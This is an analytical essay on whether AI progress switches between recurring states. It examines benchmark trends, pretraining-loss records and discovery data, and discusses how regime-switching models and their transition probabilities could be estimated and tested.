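Suppose AI progress returned to its pre-2024 pace and stayed there for two years. In Chib's model, this could be a new regime that happens to resemble an old one. If, for illustration, each new pace is drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it has a 12% chance of falling within 0.1 of the old pace of 1. One return would be only moderate evidence for recurring states. If progress later returned to within 0.1 of 1.75 as well, the probability of both coincidences would be about 1.4%, and the case for lasting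 breaks would be weak.

What a return to the old pace would mean for the feedback argument depends mostly on its cause. If chips and staff were still growing as usual, the feedback loop would have to be weaker than its supporters think, or AI's boost to research would have to have levelled off. Ge and colleagues' model would fit the slowdown but not a steady return to the old pace, because it predicts that growth would keep falling below that pace. A later speed-up would require another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. If such breakthroughs kept arriving, S-curves would also produce alternating fast and slow spells, but each fast spell would become more likely to end the longer it lasted, which is not the case in Hamilton's model.

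A defender of recurring states can accept that knowledge accumulates but reply that inputs can still be lost. Cotra describes capability as the product of better algorithms and training compute. An embargo slows the growth of compute but leaves the algorithms intact. If the current pace of 1.75 depends on compute growing fivefold a year, then by the proportional rule that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker derived, slowing that growth to about 2.5-fold a year would return progress to the old pace of 1, even though every developer would still have reasoning models. The feedback loop makes progress more vulnerable to such losses because AI researchers, unlike human ones, cannot work without chips. A company that lost half its computing capacity would also lose much of its research labour.

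This reply works for disruptions but not for the normal state. Once chips were available again, researchers would restart with the newest methods, and their pace might be 1.75 or higher rather than 1. A model could handle this by defining each state relative to a moving trend, so that a disruption cuts growth to a fifth of the normal pace at the time. The forecaster would then have to estimate the trend and the states together, and if the estimated trend changed too early or too late, ordinary quarters would look like stalls or fast spells.

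## Do measured AI trends switch between states?

The case for recurring states would be much stronger if researchers had observed AI progress change pace and later return to its earlier pace. They have mostly looked for the first change, by comparing a steady trend with one that bends, jumps or accelerates. Finding such a change wouldn't be enough to show that states recur, because a lasting break predicts it too.

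### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested its eight candidate trends on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two measures it built itself. It built one from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves on scores it had not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024, forecast the later scores and recorded the errors. It then added the next score and repeated the process until it reached the end of the data. It had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. It also dropped single scores, or a tenth of the data at a time, to see whether the ranking changed.

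On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so the test showed that progress sped up but not that the change was sudden. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks with such tight limits. However, it also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

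The two lines resemble a two-state model with an observable state, because anyone can look up whether an AI model is a reasoning model. But here the state belongs to each AI model rather than to a period. The slow state could return only if developers went back to building their best models without reasoning, so the split is closer to Chib's one-way chain than to Hamilton's model. The reasoning label also covers several changes that happened within a few months of each other, and the test can't separate their effects. Developers used reinforcement learning more heavily, and models began to write out their reasoning and used more computing power to answer each question.

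Adding a switching model to the list would probably not have changed much, because six months is too short to distinguish switching from a lasting break. Suppose, for illustration, that progress is 1.75 units per quarter in a fast state and 1 in the normal state, that each state lasts 12 quarters on average, and that progress is in the fast state now. Over the next two quarters, the switching model predicts 3.3 units of progress and a lasting break predicts 3.5. Noise over those two quarters has a standard deviation of 0.42, more than twice the difference. Over two years, the forecasts are 12.4 and 14. That gap is large enough to notice, but Epoch AI would need several two-year periods to learn much from it.

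Epoch AI's usual data also make stalls hard to see. By default it keeps only the models that set a new record, so a year without a record adds no points and shows up only as a long gap between two dates. Epoch AI repeated its tests with a value for every day, which turns such a gap into a flat stretch, and reached the same main conclusions. But it still required the five smooth curves to bend upwards, so only the bent line and the pair of lines could have shown a slowdown.

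The three measures that sped up are also not independent, because all of them rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI warns that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

### When the faster trend began

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024 for the best ECI score, which grew 90% faster after that, and to October 2024 for METR's time horizon, which grew 40% faster. A 40% speed-up would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

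The first reasoning model in Epoch AI's table, the preview of o1, came out on 12 September 2024, between the two dates. Reasoning models therefore can't have caused a speed-up that began in April, and Todd finds it ironic that the ECI's faster trend began just when people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall. But the April date may be too early. Suppose, for illustration, that in September the pace rose from 8 to 16 points a year and the level also jumped by 3 points. A bent line can't include a jump, so its steep part, extended backwards from the later scores, meets the old trend 3/(16 − 8) of a year, or four and a half months, before the true change. That would put the bend in late April.

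The size of the speed-up is also hard to pin down, because it depends on which early model one starts from. In Epoch AI's table, the best score rose from 127.3 in April 2024 to 154.0 in November 2025, or 16.6 points a year. That is about twice the pace from GLaM, a Google model of December 2021, to April 2024, which was 7.8 points a year. Starting instead from GPT-3.5, three months after GLaM, the earlier pace was 4.2 points a year, and the later pace is four times as fast. These slopes between pairs of scores are cruder than a fitted line, but the early models would affect a fitted line too.

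The same table shows an apparent stall that could come from error in a single score. The best score rose by 7.2 points in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, by only 0.8 points in the eleven and a half months between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and by 5.7 points in the next three months. A switching model fitted to these scores would include a slow state with a clear beginning and end. But the uncertainty interval around GPT-4's score runs from 114.6 to 132.7, and the version of GPT-4 released three months later scored 4 points lower. If GPT-4's true score was 122, growth was steady throughout this period.

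Time horizons also have a measurement problem, because a steadily improving model's time horizon should jump in the flat range between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that this distorts METR's chart less than one might expect. They also estimated each model's ability directly from which tasks it solved, without converting the result into human time. After rescaling, those abilities matched METR's published time horizons for frontier models almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so its chart in effect plots ability. The flat range is therefore a poor explanation for the bend in METR's chart, but it would create a false burst of progress in Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected time horizons.

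Nguyen and Fithian did not test for breaks. Their calculations do not use release dates, and they accept the exponential trend METR found. Their warning is about the future, because nobody knows whether difficulty rises with length at the same rate for tasks of several days as for shorter ones. If METR adds a range of long tasks that are all about equally hard, estimates that closely follow how long tasks take people could show a fast state that is only an artifact of the measuring scale.

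A constant percentage error in the human times wouldn't produce false states, since it would change every model's time horizon by the same factor. An error that grew with task length could produce them. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which METR's public data can't rule out. The times for those tasks would then be too short, so the newest models' time horizons would be too low and METR's chart would understate any recent speed-up.

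### OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5

Pretraining loss shows a much sharper change, at a different date. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a line with one bend to the record OpenAI published in November 2026, which covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. They left out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The second rate is about seven times the first, but the ratio could be anywhere from four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

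overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If the new pace lasts, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take between five and six months, compared with more than three years at the old pace.

The old pace was not steady, though. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, which Epoch AI's table dates a year apart. A slope of 0.022 gives about the same fall over the whole of 2022 to early 2026. After GPT-4, the loss was nearly flat for three years. The record therefore has three periods rather than two, and how we label them depends on which one we treat as normal.

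| Spell | Fall in loss per year | If the first spell was normal | If the second spell was normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | About 0.08 | Normal | Fast |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 | Close to 0 | Stalled | Normal |
| Since February 2026 | About 0.156 | Recovery | Fast |

In the third column, progress stalled and is now catching up. A straight line through GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would have reached about 0.62 by November 2026, far below 0.76, so on this view OpenAI is still behind its old trend. A straight line tends to overestimate progress, though, since losses normally get harder to reduce as they fall. In the last column, a fast state ended in 2023 and returned in 2026. Either pattern fits a switching model better than anything in the ECI does. But the first fast period consists of one step between two models, and the 2026 pace is about twice as fast, so treating them as the same state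 requires a charitable reading.

### Backlog, AI research or a faulty measure

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a version of the stall. It was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, came a model with the codename Spud, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described as two years of research bearing fruit at once. On this account OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements that its researchers had accumulated in the meantime, and used computing power that it had not been able to put to good use before. gw guesses that five or six months separate Spud from the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Since outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, there was time for more than one of them. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis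 to beat.

The rival explanation is that AI had started to speed up OpenAI's research. This would fit METR's assessment of Anthropic, which, according to Mowshowitz's summary, found that AI research labour probably caused most of that company's speed-up. OpenAI's own wording is slight evidence against this explanation. According to overfeed.news, the company said that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests that it had not done so by late 2026. AI could still have made a smaller contribution by then.

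If the cause is a backlog, it will run out, and the loss should then go back to falling at whatever pace OpenAI's current research can support. If AI is responsible, the pace should hold or increase as the models improve. Nine months is too short to rule out either explanation, particularly since a backlog could take a long time to clear. If OpenAI missed two years of progress at 0.08 a year, it would have 0.16 to make up. The current pace exceeds 0.08 by 0.076 a year, so catching up would take about two years, until early 2028.

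The loss may also not really have changed course. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts it but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. He also passes on a concern about the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into fragments before a model reads it. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o. If the new fragments are longer, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per fragment rises even for a model that is no worse at predicting the text as a whole. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 3% fewer fragments (an illustrative figure), a model with GPT-4's skill would score 0.94 instead of 0.91. Without a correction, that rise would hide more than a year of progress at the old pace and account for part of the flat spell after GPT-4. But the switch came almost two years before the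 bend of February 2026, so it could hardly explain the speed-up, though it could exaggerate the stall.

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December 2026, helps to choose between these explanations. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable. According to METR, as reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was rather flat.

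Anthropic found a change in the same direction on different data, so an artefact of OpenAI's sample is less likely to be the whole explanation. This result also supports gw's account of the stall, which appears to have been OpenAI's own problem rather than a limit that every developer had reached. The ratio of seven is so high largely because its denominator is very small. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster, so some common cause, such as help from AI or more computing power, probably contributed.

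### Stalled by one measure, fast by another

OpenAI's models were improving quickly for most of its flat period. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) gives pairs of figures from Anthropic's post, with capability measured on the company's own index, AECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

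Between GPT-4o and o3, which OpenAI released eleven months apart, the loss fell by about 0.002, a tenth of what the pre-2026 slope of 0.022 a year would give. That is slow enough to count easily as a stall in the running example. Over the same period, AECI rose by 22 points. Epoch AI's public index rose by 18, about two and a half times the pace from GLaM to GPT-4 Turbo. Two forecasters applying Hamilton's filter to these months could therefore have disagreed, with one nearly certain of a stall because they used the loss and the other nearly certain of a fast state because they used an index.

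The measures don't rank the models in the same order. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3, but its AECI score is 12 points worse. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140. Large-scale reinforcement learning, which the loss doesn't account for, produced most of these gains.

In 2026 the measures disagreed in the opposite direction. Loss began to fall much faster in February, but neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break at that time, according to Techkoll. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers offered a possible explanation. Loss depends on how well a model predicts one fragment of text at a time, whereas most benchmarks let it write as long an answer as it needs, and models differ in how well they use that length. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly at using long answers from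 2023 to 2025, and mainly at prediction in 2026. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its research notes get less review than its reports.

If that is right, a steady trend can hide two switching ones. Suppose one skill contributes 0.2 units a quarter and the other 0.8, and then the rates swap. Each skill has changed state, but their sum grows by 1 unit a quarter throughout. Anyone who fitted a switching model to the sum would find a single state. Forecasts from that model would be accurate until both skills were slow in the same quarter, an outcome to which the model would assign almost no probability.

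Researchers can estimate how much each skill contributes to the index for models whose weights are public. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss but different release dates. Their ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If loss stopped improving entirely, capability would therefore still grow at about half its usual pace, far from the 0.2 of the stalled state.

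The same estimate makes the absence of a break in 2026 more puzzling. If the other 48% of growth came from falling loss, and the effect were proportional, then a loss that fell seven times as fast would raise the ECI's pace to 0.52 + 0.48 × 7, or nearly four times the old one. METR found no speed-up close to that size. This calculation is rough, because Ivanov doubts that his result carries over to closed models, and OpenAI's models clearly got much less than half of their gains from loss before 2026. But a fourfold speed-up would still be hard to miss. Either a given fall in OpenAI's loss adds less capability than it seems to among open models, or progress in later training slowed at about the same time, or part of the change in loss isn't real.

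### One speed-up per company

The frontier is the best score of any company, so its pace can change when a different company takes the lead. In Epoch AI's table, the lead changed seven times between March 2023 and November 2025, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all leading at some point.

nostalgebraist thinks that this explains the 2024 speed-up. Once OpenAI's pace had roughly doubled, its models overtook the others, and for a while the frontier was simply OpenAI's trend. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up in 2024. Since Anthropic had been slightly faster to begin with, its own doubling in late 2025 let it catch up and become the frontier in turn. The frontier as a whole has not doubled its pace twice, as one would expect if both speed-ups had affected everybody.

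Epoch AI's table, which ends in December 2025, supports the first part of this. Each slope below is calculated from two models, so it is rough.

| Company | Period before | Points a year | Period after | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, 2022–2024 | 4.5 | GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, 2024–2025 | 15.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2023–2024 | 11.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, 2024–2025 | 13.9 |

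OpenAI's pace of improvement more than tripled in the middle of 2024, while Anthropic's hardly changed. Claude 2's score has an uncertainty interval almost 20 points wide, so Anthropic's early pace could have been quite different from the estimate. But it would have to have been about half the estimate for Anthropic to have sped up as much as the frontier did.

METR favours help from AI as the explanation for Anthropic's later speed-up, while nostalgebraist attributes it to the late arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning. If nostalgebraist is right, the pace should stay at about double, whereas an AI-driven speed-up could keep growing. METR acknowledges that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. The argument over whether Claude Mythos Preview was a jump concerns the same stretch of data.

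A switching model's results depend on whether it is fitted to the frontier or to a single company. Suppose two companies are level and growing at 1, and one then slows to 0.2 for two years (illustrative). The frontier keeps growing at 1 because the other company sets all the records. A series of best scores therefore shows a stall or a disruption only if it hits every leading company at once. OpenAI's trouble with pretraining would not have shown up in such a series even without the gains from reasoning. Separate series for several companies would give more information about how often states change, although they share many of the same causes.

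### Breaks in the pace of discovery

A change of state in AI progress might also show up in what people discover with AI. In August 2026, METR's note *How much has discovery accelerated?* collected every suitable data series its researchers could find and looked for changes of slope around January 2026. The researchers judged the slopes by eye, used AI agents to gather the data, and included only public discoveries.

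Reports of software vulnerabilities sped up sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026. The data-transfer tool cURL went from 9 to 36 by late June. Yet the number of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to exploit rose only 10% in the first half of 2026, versus 45% for all reported vulnerabilities in the same data. METR also points out that people had been spending heavily on using AI to look for vulnerabilities. More searching can produce a break in the trend of discoveries even if the pace of AI progress has not changed.

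In mathematics, METR saw a likely speed-up but had trouble measuring it. The number of new papers in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, but AI had solved only three problems from the well-known lists METR checked. That part of the note was soon out of date. By early December, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

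METR found no clear change in seven series on the efficiency of algorithms, but two of them contain long slow spells. One is the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how quickly the work grows as the matrices get larger. Researchers lowered it from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.376 in 1990, and then by only another 0.004 up to 2024. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method that brought it to 2.25. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), the company then proved in November that no method can do better. The 36 nearly flat years ended in a single drop almost thirty times as large as all the progress made during them. A switching model would have classified those years as a stall and predicted a return to the old pace, but the series instead made one jump and can never move again.

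The other is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Progress was slight from January to August 2025 and has been regular again since September 2025. This is the clearest case in METR's collection of a series that slowed down and then recovered. However, the competition has no established normal pace, because entrants spent most of 2024 catching up with methods that the leading companies already used, so it is hard to say how fully it recovered. AI is credited with only five contributions, although METR thinks entrants may have used it elsewhere without mentioning it.

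### Changes, returns and disruptions

The table counts a change of pace where the researchers who studied a series found one, and a return where growth later went back to roughly an earlier pace.

| Series | Changes of pace | Returns to an earlier pace | Disruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, best score | 1 (2024) | 0 | 0 |
| METR's time horizon | 1 (2024) | 0 | 0 |
| Epoch AI's mathematics index | 1 (with reasoning models) | 0 | 0 |
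| Epoch AI's WeirdML index | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1 (late 2025) | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 1 (2026), or 2 if the step to GPT-4 counts as a spell | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic's pretraining loss | 1 (2026), unclear | 0 | 0 |
| nanoGPT speedrun | 2 (both in 2025) | 1, arguably | 0 |

Adding up the second column would count some events several times. The speed-ups in the first three rows probably have the same cause, which leaves about three separate events among the leading companies: OpenAI's reasoning models in 2024, Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025, and the faster fall in pretraining loss in 2026. All three were speed-ups, and as far as anyone has measured, none has ended.

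The two possible returns come from narrow series, one about a single stage of training at one company and the other about a hobbyists' competition. There are no completed returns for general capability. Both possible returns followed a stall during which the supply of money and chips continued. No series covers a disruption, because the inputs to frontier AI have never fallen since the records began.

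## Can the transition probabilities be estimated?

If AI progress switches between states, a forecaster needs to know how likely each state is to end. If the states were visible, the forecaster could estimate this by counting. The estimated chance that a disruption starts in a given quarter would be the number of times one has started, divided by the number of quarters in which one could have started. For the years the ECI covers, that is zero divided by fewer than 20.

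The other probabilities are almost as hard to estimate. The five-state model described earlier has seven of them. For general capability, the record contains a switch for only one, the move from normal to fast progress.

### Counting switches

If 16 quarters pass without a disruption, maximum likelihood estimates the quarterly probability of one starting as zero, because no other value makes that record more likely. Zero would be a poor estimate, since rates above zero could easily produce the same record. At the running example's illustrative rate of 1/72 a quarter, the probability of 16 quarters without a disruption is 80%, and at 1/20 a quarter it is still 44%.

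Bayesian estimation avoids this by starting from a prior, a distribution over the possible values before any data come in. A uniform prior treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It has the same effect as adding two imaginary quarters to the record, one in which a disruption started and one in which none did. With those included, the record has one disruption in 18 quarters, so the mean estimate is 1/18, or 5.6% a quarter.

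A Jeffreys prior follows a rule designed to give equivalent answers whether the forecaster works with the probability, the odds or another version of the same quantity. Here it puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and adds only half an imaginary quarter of each kind, so the mean estimate is 0.5/17, or 2.9%. Hamilton's survey gives the general version, in which the forecaster adds the prior's imaginary moves between each pair of states to those in the data.

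| Assumption | Chance that a disruption starts, per quarter | Chance of at least one in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior, 16 quiet quarters | 5.6% | 54% |
| Jeffreys prior, 16 quiet quarters | 2.9% | 33% |
| Running example (illustrative) | 1.4% | 24% |

The first two rows use the same data, so the whole difference between 54% and 33% comes from the prior. Neither prior describes what anyone believes, since both imply a 50% chance of a disruption every quarter before any data are included.

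Measuring more often wouldn't help. The same four years contain 48 months or about 1,460 days. A uniform prior on the monthly probability gives an estimated 5.8% chance of a disruption per quarter, and a uniform prior on the daily probability gives 5.9%. Daily data has about ninety times as many points as quarterly data, but the estimate barely changes because none of those points contains a disruption.

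Now suppose that a disruption lasts eight quarters. The forecaster has seen the disrupted state continue seven times and end once. With a uniform prior, the 95% interval for the chance that it ends in a given quarter runs from 2.8% to 48%, so the mean length of a disruption could be from about 2 to 36 quarters. After five disruptions that averaged eight quarters, which would take a century to collect at the running example's rate, the interval for the mean length would be about 4 to 18 quarters.

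For a state that has never occurred, the estimate of its length depends entirely on the prior. The uniform prior implies an absurd, infinite expected length because it gives too much weight to states that almost never end. The expected length becomes finite only after a spell in the state has ended. None of the recent speed-ups in AI has ended, so the uniform prior also gives the fast state an infinite expected length.

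Estimates from real data are also imprecise, even with much more data. *Asymptotic Null Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio Test in Markov Switching Models* (Garcia, 1995) lists Hamilton's 1989 estimates with their standard errors. The estimated chance that a recession continues from one quarter to the next is 0.755, with a standard error of 0.097. Two standard errors either way give a mean recession length between 2.3 and 20 quarters, even though the data cover 33 years and seven official recessions.

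These standard errors account for the states being hidden, but the calculations for AI assumed that the forecaster always knew the state, so the true uncertainty for AI would be even larger than calculated.

### One state or two?

A forecaster might first want to test whether two states are needed. The usual method compares the fit of the one-state and two-state models using the likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the difference between their log-likelihoods. If the larger model's extra parameter is unnecessary, the statistic should exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time.

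The standard significance threshold is wrong for switching models. If both states have the same average growth, switching between them changes nothing, so all transition probabilities fit equally well. In effect, the estimation searches over spells of different lengths and frequencies and keeps the pattern that best matches the noise. A series with a single state therefore produces large test statistics much more often than standard theory predicts.

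Two similar states are also unusually hard to tell apart, because a small gap between their averages barely changes the likelihood. *Optimal test for Markov switching* (Carrasco and Hu, 2004) shows that the smallest gap a test can detect shrinks with the fourth root of the number of observations rather than the square root. Detecting a gap half as wide therefore takes 16 times as much data, instead of the usual four times.

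Hansen (1992), in *The Likelihood Ratio Test under Nonstandard Conditions*, derived a bound on how large the statistic can get by chance and applied it to Hamilton's model of US GNP. He could not reject a linear model with one state, but he found strong evidence for a different two-state model, in which the states arrive independently over time and the effect of growth two quarters earlier also changes with the state. This model is closer to the jump account than to Hamilton's model.

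Garcia derived an approximate distribution for the statistic instead of a bound. On Hamilton's data the statistic is 4.81, which would reject a single state at about the 3% level under the standard theory. It falls short of Garcia's 5% threshold of 8.59. Under Garcia's distribution, more than a quarter of samples from a single-state process would give a value of at least 4.81.

He also simulated the test on the assumption that Hamilton's estimates were exactly right. In that case, the test would detect the second state close to 80% of the time, and going by his simulated values, a statistic as low as 4.81 would turn up only about 6% of the time. A statistic that low would be fairly ordinary if GNP growth had one state, so the result is some evidence for one state over Hamilton's model.

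Cho and White (2007), in *Testing for Regime Switching*, simplified the problem by ignoring the order of the observations and testing whether the data look like a mixture of two distributions. They applied the test to a classic study of a cartel, rather than to GNP, and confirmed its findings. But Carter and Steigerwald (2012), in *Testing for Regime Switching*, showed that when a series depends on its own past values, the estimates used in the test may not approach the true values, however much data is available. Cho and White accepted the correction and set out conditions under which the test still works.

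The test in Carrasco, Hu and Ploberger's *Optimal test for Markov switching parameters* requires fitting only the one-state model. If the average switches, that model will make runs of errors in the same direction, so the test multiplies errors from different quarters together and gives less weight to pairs that are further apart. Hamilton used this test in 2005 to reject a linear model of unemployment. On his original GNP data, the test does not reject the one-state model. Dufour and Luger got the same result with their own test in *Identification-robust moment-based tests for Markov-switching in autoregressive models* (2017) and called those data "entirely compatible" with a linear model.

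Rodriguez Rondon and Dufour's *Monte Carlo Likelihood Ratio Tests for Markov Switching Models* (2023) proposed tests that simulate the statistic rather than approximate its distribution. Their software paper, *MSTest* (2024), compares several methods on the same GNP data. The table gives p-values for Hamilton's version of the model, in which only average growth switches. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is only one state. Ranges cover two variants of a test.

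| Test | Data to 1984 | Data to 2010 | Data to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Carrasco and colleagues | 0.18–0.28 | 0.15–0.49 | 0.18–0.21 |
| Rodriguez Rondon and Dufour | 0.30–0.46 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.01 |

Even with 73 years of data, different tests give conflicting results on whether there is more than one state. Their results match within each sample if the amount of noise can also switch. In that case, no test rejects a single state in the data to 1984, and all of them reject it in both longer samples.

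In the data to 2010, Rodriguez Rondon and Dufour found one noisy state, which mostly covers the years before the mid-1980s, and one calm state afterwards. Average growth hardly differs between them, at 0.71% and 0.81% a quarter, so the extra state is not a recession. The noisy state sometimes returns during later recessions, but otherwise the change looks a lot like a lasting break. They found a recession state only when they extended the data to 2022, which gave three states, and it did not cover the milder recessions.

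The probabilities for these states are also poorly known. The *Supplement to "Optimal Test for Markov Switching Parameters"* (Carrasco, Hu and Ploberger, 2014) estimates that one of the two states continues from one quarter to the next with probability 0.967, with a standard error of 0.031. This implies that the state lasts 30 quarters on average, but the average falls to 16 quarters if the probability is one standard error lower and rises to 500 if it is one standard error higher.

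For AI, the tests would have far less data, with fewer than 20 quarters available. Rodriguez Rondon and Dufour simulated two states whose averages were two standard deviations of noise apart, each with a 0.9 probability of continuing. With 100 observations, the more powerful of their two tests detected the second state 49% of the time, while Carrasco and colleagues' tests detected it 16% and 24% of the time. With 200 observations, the best test detected it 81% of the time. Dufour and Luger found that their tests generally do better when the series switches more often, and waiting longer within one state adds no switches.

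More data of the same kind helps little when the states are close together. In simulations in Kasahara and Shimotsu's *Testing the Number of Regimes in Markov Regime Switching Models* (2018), three tests rejected the hypothesis of a single state only about 4% to 6% of the time when the states' averages were 0.4 standard deviations apart, compared with the roughly 5% expected if there were no second state. In the AI example, that gap corresponds to a fast state with a pace of 1.12 instead of 1.

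A test that fails to detect regime switching would therefore provide almost no evidence that AI progress has only one state. A break in the trend or a smooth acceleration could also produce a positive result.

### Borrowing from other histories

Since AI hasn't had a disruption, a forecaster could take the probabilities from something that has. Business cycles have the best records. Consumption disasters, which Nakamura and colleagues studied, are rarer and last longer. AI itself has had two "winters", usually dated to the mid-1970s and the years around 1990, each lasting roughly six years.

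AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) looked at 11 measures of technology, such as the land speed record, the efficiency of tractors and the highest temperature at which a material superconducts. These measures contain 23 periods of progress, which last 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which last 21.

| Source of the borrowed rate | Chance of a slow spell starting, per quarter | Mean length in quarters | Share of time slow |
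|---|---|---|---|
| US recessions, official dates | 5% | 4.5 | 18% |
| Consumption disasters | 0.7% | 24 | 14% |
| AI winters (rough) | 0.9% | 24 | 17% |
| Technology plateaus | 1% | 84 | 45% |
| Running example (illustrative) | 1.4% | 8 | 10% |

If recessions are excluded, slow spells start at surprisingly similar rates, but their lengths differ much more. A forecast based on technology plateaus would have a slow spell last almost 20 years longer than a forecast based on recessions.

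Recessions can cut AI funding, so their frequency is relevant, but most may not. The 2020 recession, for example, did not stop the growth in training compute. If one recession in four cut AI's inputs, disruptions would start in about 1.25% of quarters, close to the rate in the running example. The 5% comes from the economic record, but the "one in four" is a guess, and it should probably be higher now that AI companies depend much more on outside capital.

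The AI winters happened in the right field, but when AI had little revenue and no common measure of capability. They show that money can leave AI and come back, but we can't use them to estimate the pace of progress during a disruption. Even if we accept that each lasted six years, two finished winters and a uniform prior give a mean winter length anywhere from 7 to 78 quarters.

AI Impacts' cases are the best evidence that a stalled technology can start improving again. The record for the tallest structure did not change for 46 years and then rose. A stall can also follow very fast progress. Lasers raised the maximum intensity of artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, and progress then stopped for 19 years.

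The averages are less useful. AI Impacts picked out the plateaus by eye, and none is shorter than five years. At least three were still under way when the data ended, which makes the average length too low. Most of the measures are records, so some plateaus may be ordinary gaps between records.

The causes also vary. AI Impacts suggests physical limits, perfected designs, price changes, regulation and shifts in research effort, and notes that several plateaus occurred during the Second World War. Some of these would be stalls and others disruptions, so a single rate estimated from all 18 would mix the two states that an AI forecaster most needs to distinguish.

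A borrowed rate can serve as a prior, but the forecaster has to decide how much weight to give it. Suppose they borrow the running example's 1/72 and give it the weight of 72 observed quarters of AI progress. Sixteen quiet quarters then lower the estimate from 1.4% to 1.1%. With a weight of only 18 quarters, the estimate falls to 0.7%. No data from outside AI can determine the right weight, because that depends on how similar AI is to the source of the rate.

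### Probabilities that change with conditions

A fixed rate may be wrong even if the average is right, because the danger is greater at some times than others. In 1994 the economist Andrew Filardo let the transition probabilities in Hamilton's model depend on leading indicators, which tend to move before the economy does. Estima, a maker of statistical software, gives this formula for such a model:

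probability = 1/(1 + exp(−(c₀ + c₁z)))

Here z is the indicator. If c₁ is zero, the probability is fixed. Hamilton's filter works as before, except that it predicts each quarter using that quarter's transition probabilities.

For AI, z might be an index of strain in the chip supply. With illustrative values of c₀ = −4.26 and c₁ = 1, the chance of a disruption is 1.4% a quarter when the index is 0, 3.7% when it is 1 and 9.4% when it is 2. Estimating c₁ would require data from several disruptions that started at different levels of strain, so for now the forecaster would have to choose its value.

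*A further test of the influence of leading indicators on the probability* (1998) reports that Filardo's indicators had a statistically significant effect on the transition probabilities and substantially improved the dating of business cycles. But according to Estima, his published results contain clear errors, and nobody can reproduce them from the data he provided. *Choosing information variables for transition probabilities* describes how the idea of letting indicators affect the transition probabilities has nevertheless spread to work on interest rates, exchange rates and asset bubbles.

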